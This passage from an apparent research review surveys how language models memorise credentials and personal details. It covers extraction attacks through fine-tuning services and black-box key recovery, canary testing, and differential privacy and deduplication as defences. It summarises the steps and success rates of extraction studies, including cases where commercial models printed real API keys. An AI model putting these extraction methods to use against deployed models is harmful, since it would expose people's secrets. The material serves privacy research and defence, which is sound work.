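For credentials, the most relevant test used email addresses made of 12 random characters, which can't be guessed from a name. The model output 95% of these correctly after the first training and 1% after training on the Wikipedia text. The attack raised that only to 2%. Li and colleagues ran this test with an earlier version of their method, so the comparison is imperfect, but a random key is much more like these addresses than like an ordinary work email. A password that contains its owner's name or birthday falls somewhere between the two.

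Borkar and colleagues found that some addresses a model did not reveal soon after seeing them became extractable later, through ordinary training on similar ones, with no attacker involved. In some of their tests, such addresses made up to a third of what the model had memorised. The researchers identified 177 of them and repeated the relevant part of the training without any text that shared a name with the address. All but 10 then could not be extracted. Passwords seem more likely than random API keys to resurface this way, because people's passwords often share words and names, whereas random keys have little in common beyond a fixed opening such as "ghp_".

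Attackers may not need a model's weights to fine-tune it, because several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's paid interface and then extracted passages of *New York Times* articles that were in its earlier training data. A customer with this access is still a query user but has some of the power of a weights holder, so a company that sells fine-tuning should test its models before and after fine-tuning.

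### API keys from models in use

Made-up four-digit codes and email addresses are much shorter than most API keys. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested API keys in the formats of five companies. They fine-tuned three open models on 100 short programs, each containing a different key, and then acted as an attacker who had slightly altered versions of the programs but could see only the models' output.

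Asking the model to continue the program recovered an average of 28 to 44 keys out of 100, depending on the model. The researchers' own method, which trains a second model on the answers, recovered 34 to 49. The results varied greatly by key format. In the best case, the method recovered 65 Google keys out of 100 but only 17 OpenAI keys, perhaps because OpenAI's keys are longer.

This shows that a model can reproduce a whole key. It doesn't show how often that would happen with chat data, because the training set contained only the 100 programs with keys, and the loss covered all of the code. A missed key in a company's corpus would be one string among millions of conversations. The attacker would also have to sort real keys from invented ones. In the tests, only about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys and 24% of the plausible Google keys were real, and trying the invented ones on a live service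 might attract attention.

Zhao and colleagues then tried three models that people already use. They show six keys that the models produced: three from Alibaba's Qwen3-27B, one from OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Five were for the AI company DeepSeek's service and one for Google's. They found each key in public code on GitHub but, for ethical reasons, did not test whether any still worked.

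The result shows that commercial models can retain complete keys from their training data and print them for an ordinary user, so a company can't rely on the model's other safeguards to catch what its scrubber missed. It isn't evidence that anyone's chats have leaked through a model. The keys were already on GitHub, so the models probably learned them from public code, and an attacker could also have found them with a search.

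### Testing a model with canaries

A company can plant canaries (fake credentials) in its fine-tuning data and check whether the model reproduces them. It should plant them in the raw transcripts, before the scrubber runs. The share the scrubber removes would give its recall for those kinds of credential in that company's conversations, a figure nobody has published. Testing the model for the remaining canaries would show how readily it memorises what the scrubber misses.

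The canaries need to resemble the secrets the company is worried about. If they are all API keys in standard formats, the scrubber will remove nearly all of them and the test won't measure whether the model leaks passwords. Some canaries should appear in both the message and the reply, and others in only one. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with another secret in its place, and reporting exposure separately from whether the model printed the secret. They also advise stating when in training the canaries appeared. In their bank experiment, a test that put all its canaries in the last fifth of a run with a falling learning rate would have found almost nothing.

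Too many canaries can raise each other's exposure and make the result look worse than it is. A company could train a second model with far fewer canaries and compare the two, although this doubles the cost of training.

A tester also has to separate recall from copying and guessing. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) looked for Enron contact details in three models whose original training data included the emails. Between 29% and 53% of the details the models printed were already in the input, mostly because the prompts began with real email headers, which contain addresses. The researchers did not count these as leaks.

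They also found that testing with single questions can miss leaks. When the models had a search tool, they disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many contact details over ten turns with the conversation history kept as with it cleared. Keeping only the previous turn produced almost the whole effect. These models had learned the details in their original training, so the size of the effect may differ for fine-tuning data.

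It is harder to tell whether a model has memorised a passage or guessed it. Cooper criticises a study of copyrighted books for counting matches of only five words, when researchers normally require at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) to call a passage memorised. The study also gave the model detailed summaries, which may have contained some of the wording, and did not run the comparisons that would show how many matches occurred by chance.

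A random 32-character key is much shorter than 37 words, but a model would not produce it by chance, so one exact match is strong evidence that the model memorised it. A match on a PIN or a common password is weaker evidence, because a model that prints "sunshine" after "my password is" may have learned it elsewhere. The tester can check by giving the same prompts to the model before fine-tuning and counting only the difference. Without this comparison, Szep and colleagues would have reported that their model memorised 11.3% of the details in the financial documents, instead of a rise of 1.3 percentage points.

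Even a careful test covers only the prompts the tester tried. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a better prompt might extract more, and that results from short made-up codes may not apply to natural text.

### Training with noise

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one record, including records with secrets that no detector recognised. Developers usually apply it by changing how each training step combines the examples in a batch. For a batch of B examples, the step uses

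$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here g is the gradient, the adjustment to the weights computed from example i alone, and C is a cap on its size. An example with an unusual secret in the reply often has a large gradient because the model predicts the secret badly, and the cap shrinks that gradient. Random noise proportional to C then hides whether the example was in the batch.

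Szep and colleagues tried this on their three datasets with ε = 6 and δ = 0.00001, using a model with about one billion parameters.

| Correct completions by the model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in hospital letters, first letter supplied | 25 | 46 | 27 |
| Names in synthetic financial documents | 3,402 | 3,601 | 3,563 |

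Differential privacy succeeded only on the hospital letters, where the count fell nearly to its level before fine-tuning and the task score fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. On the financial documents, it had almost no effect on the names, and accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. On the pathology reports, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.55, and none of the three versions of the model completed a name correctly when it always picked the most likely next word. By a looser count, which includes any output that matches a detail of the same kind anywhere in the reports, the original model produced 265 matches, the model after ordinary fine-tuning 130, and the model with differential privacy 269. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model to write in a clinical style and guess fewer names, and the noise added for differential privacy seems to have prevented this.

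The researchers call the method unstable and say its results varied a lot between runs. Yet in three runs on the hospital letters, its task scores were almost identical, and there they describe it as the most stable approach. The instability may come mainly from the difficulty of finding settings that work, since the method needed much larger batches and higher learning rates. It also protected less well in their eight-billion-parameter model, where direct preference optimisation did better. That approach trains the model to prefer text with the personal details masked, and it cut the number of names completed from 48 to 3. But it may only make the model less likely to print what it has memorised, and Cooper notes that later fine-tuning can undo this sort of training.

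For credentials, the main weakness of differential privacy is that it counts records and doesn't recognise that several contain the same secret. Suppose a key appears in k conversations. Comparing the full corpus with one that lacks the first conversation, then with one that lacks the first two, and so on, means applying the definition k times:

$$\Pr[\text{key} \mid k \text{ chats}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{key} \mid 0 \text{ chats}] + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

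A model that never saw a random key has practically no chance of printing it, so only the last term matters. With ε = 6 and δ = 0.00001, that term limits the chance to 1 in 100,000 if the key is in one conversation and about 1 in 250 if it is in two. With three, the term exceeds 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. These are worst-case limits, and the real chance may be far lower. But the keys in WildChat appeared in an average of about 2.5 conversations, so repeats are common enough to matter.

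A developer could treat all of one person's conversations as a single record, but this requires more noise and still fails if colleagues share the key. Removing duplicates is simpler. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite two 2022 studies that found models memorise less when developers delete repeated text. Several people in WildChat had pasted the same prompt into many conversations, so keeping one conversation per prompt would remove many of the repeated keys, including any that the detector didn't recognise. This approach would miss a key that somebody pasted into different scripts, and it can't help with a password that thousands of people share.
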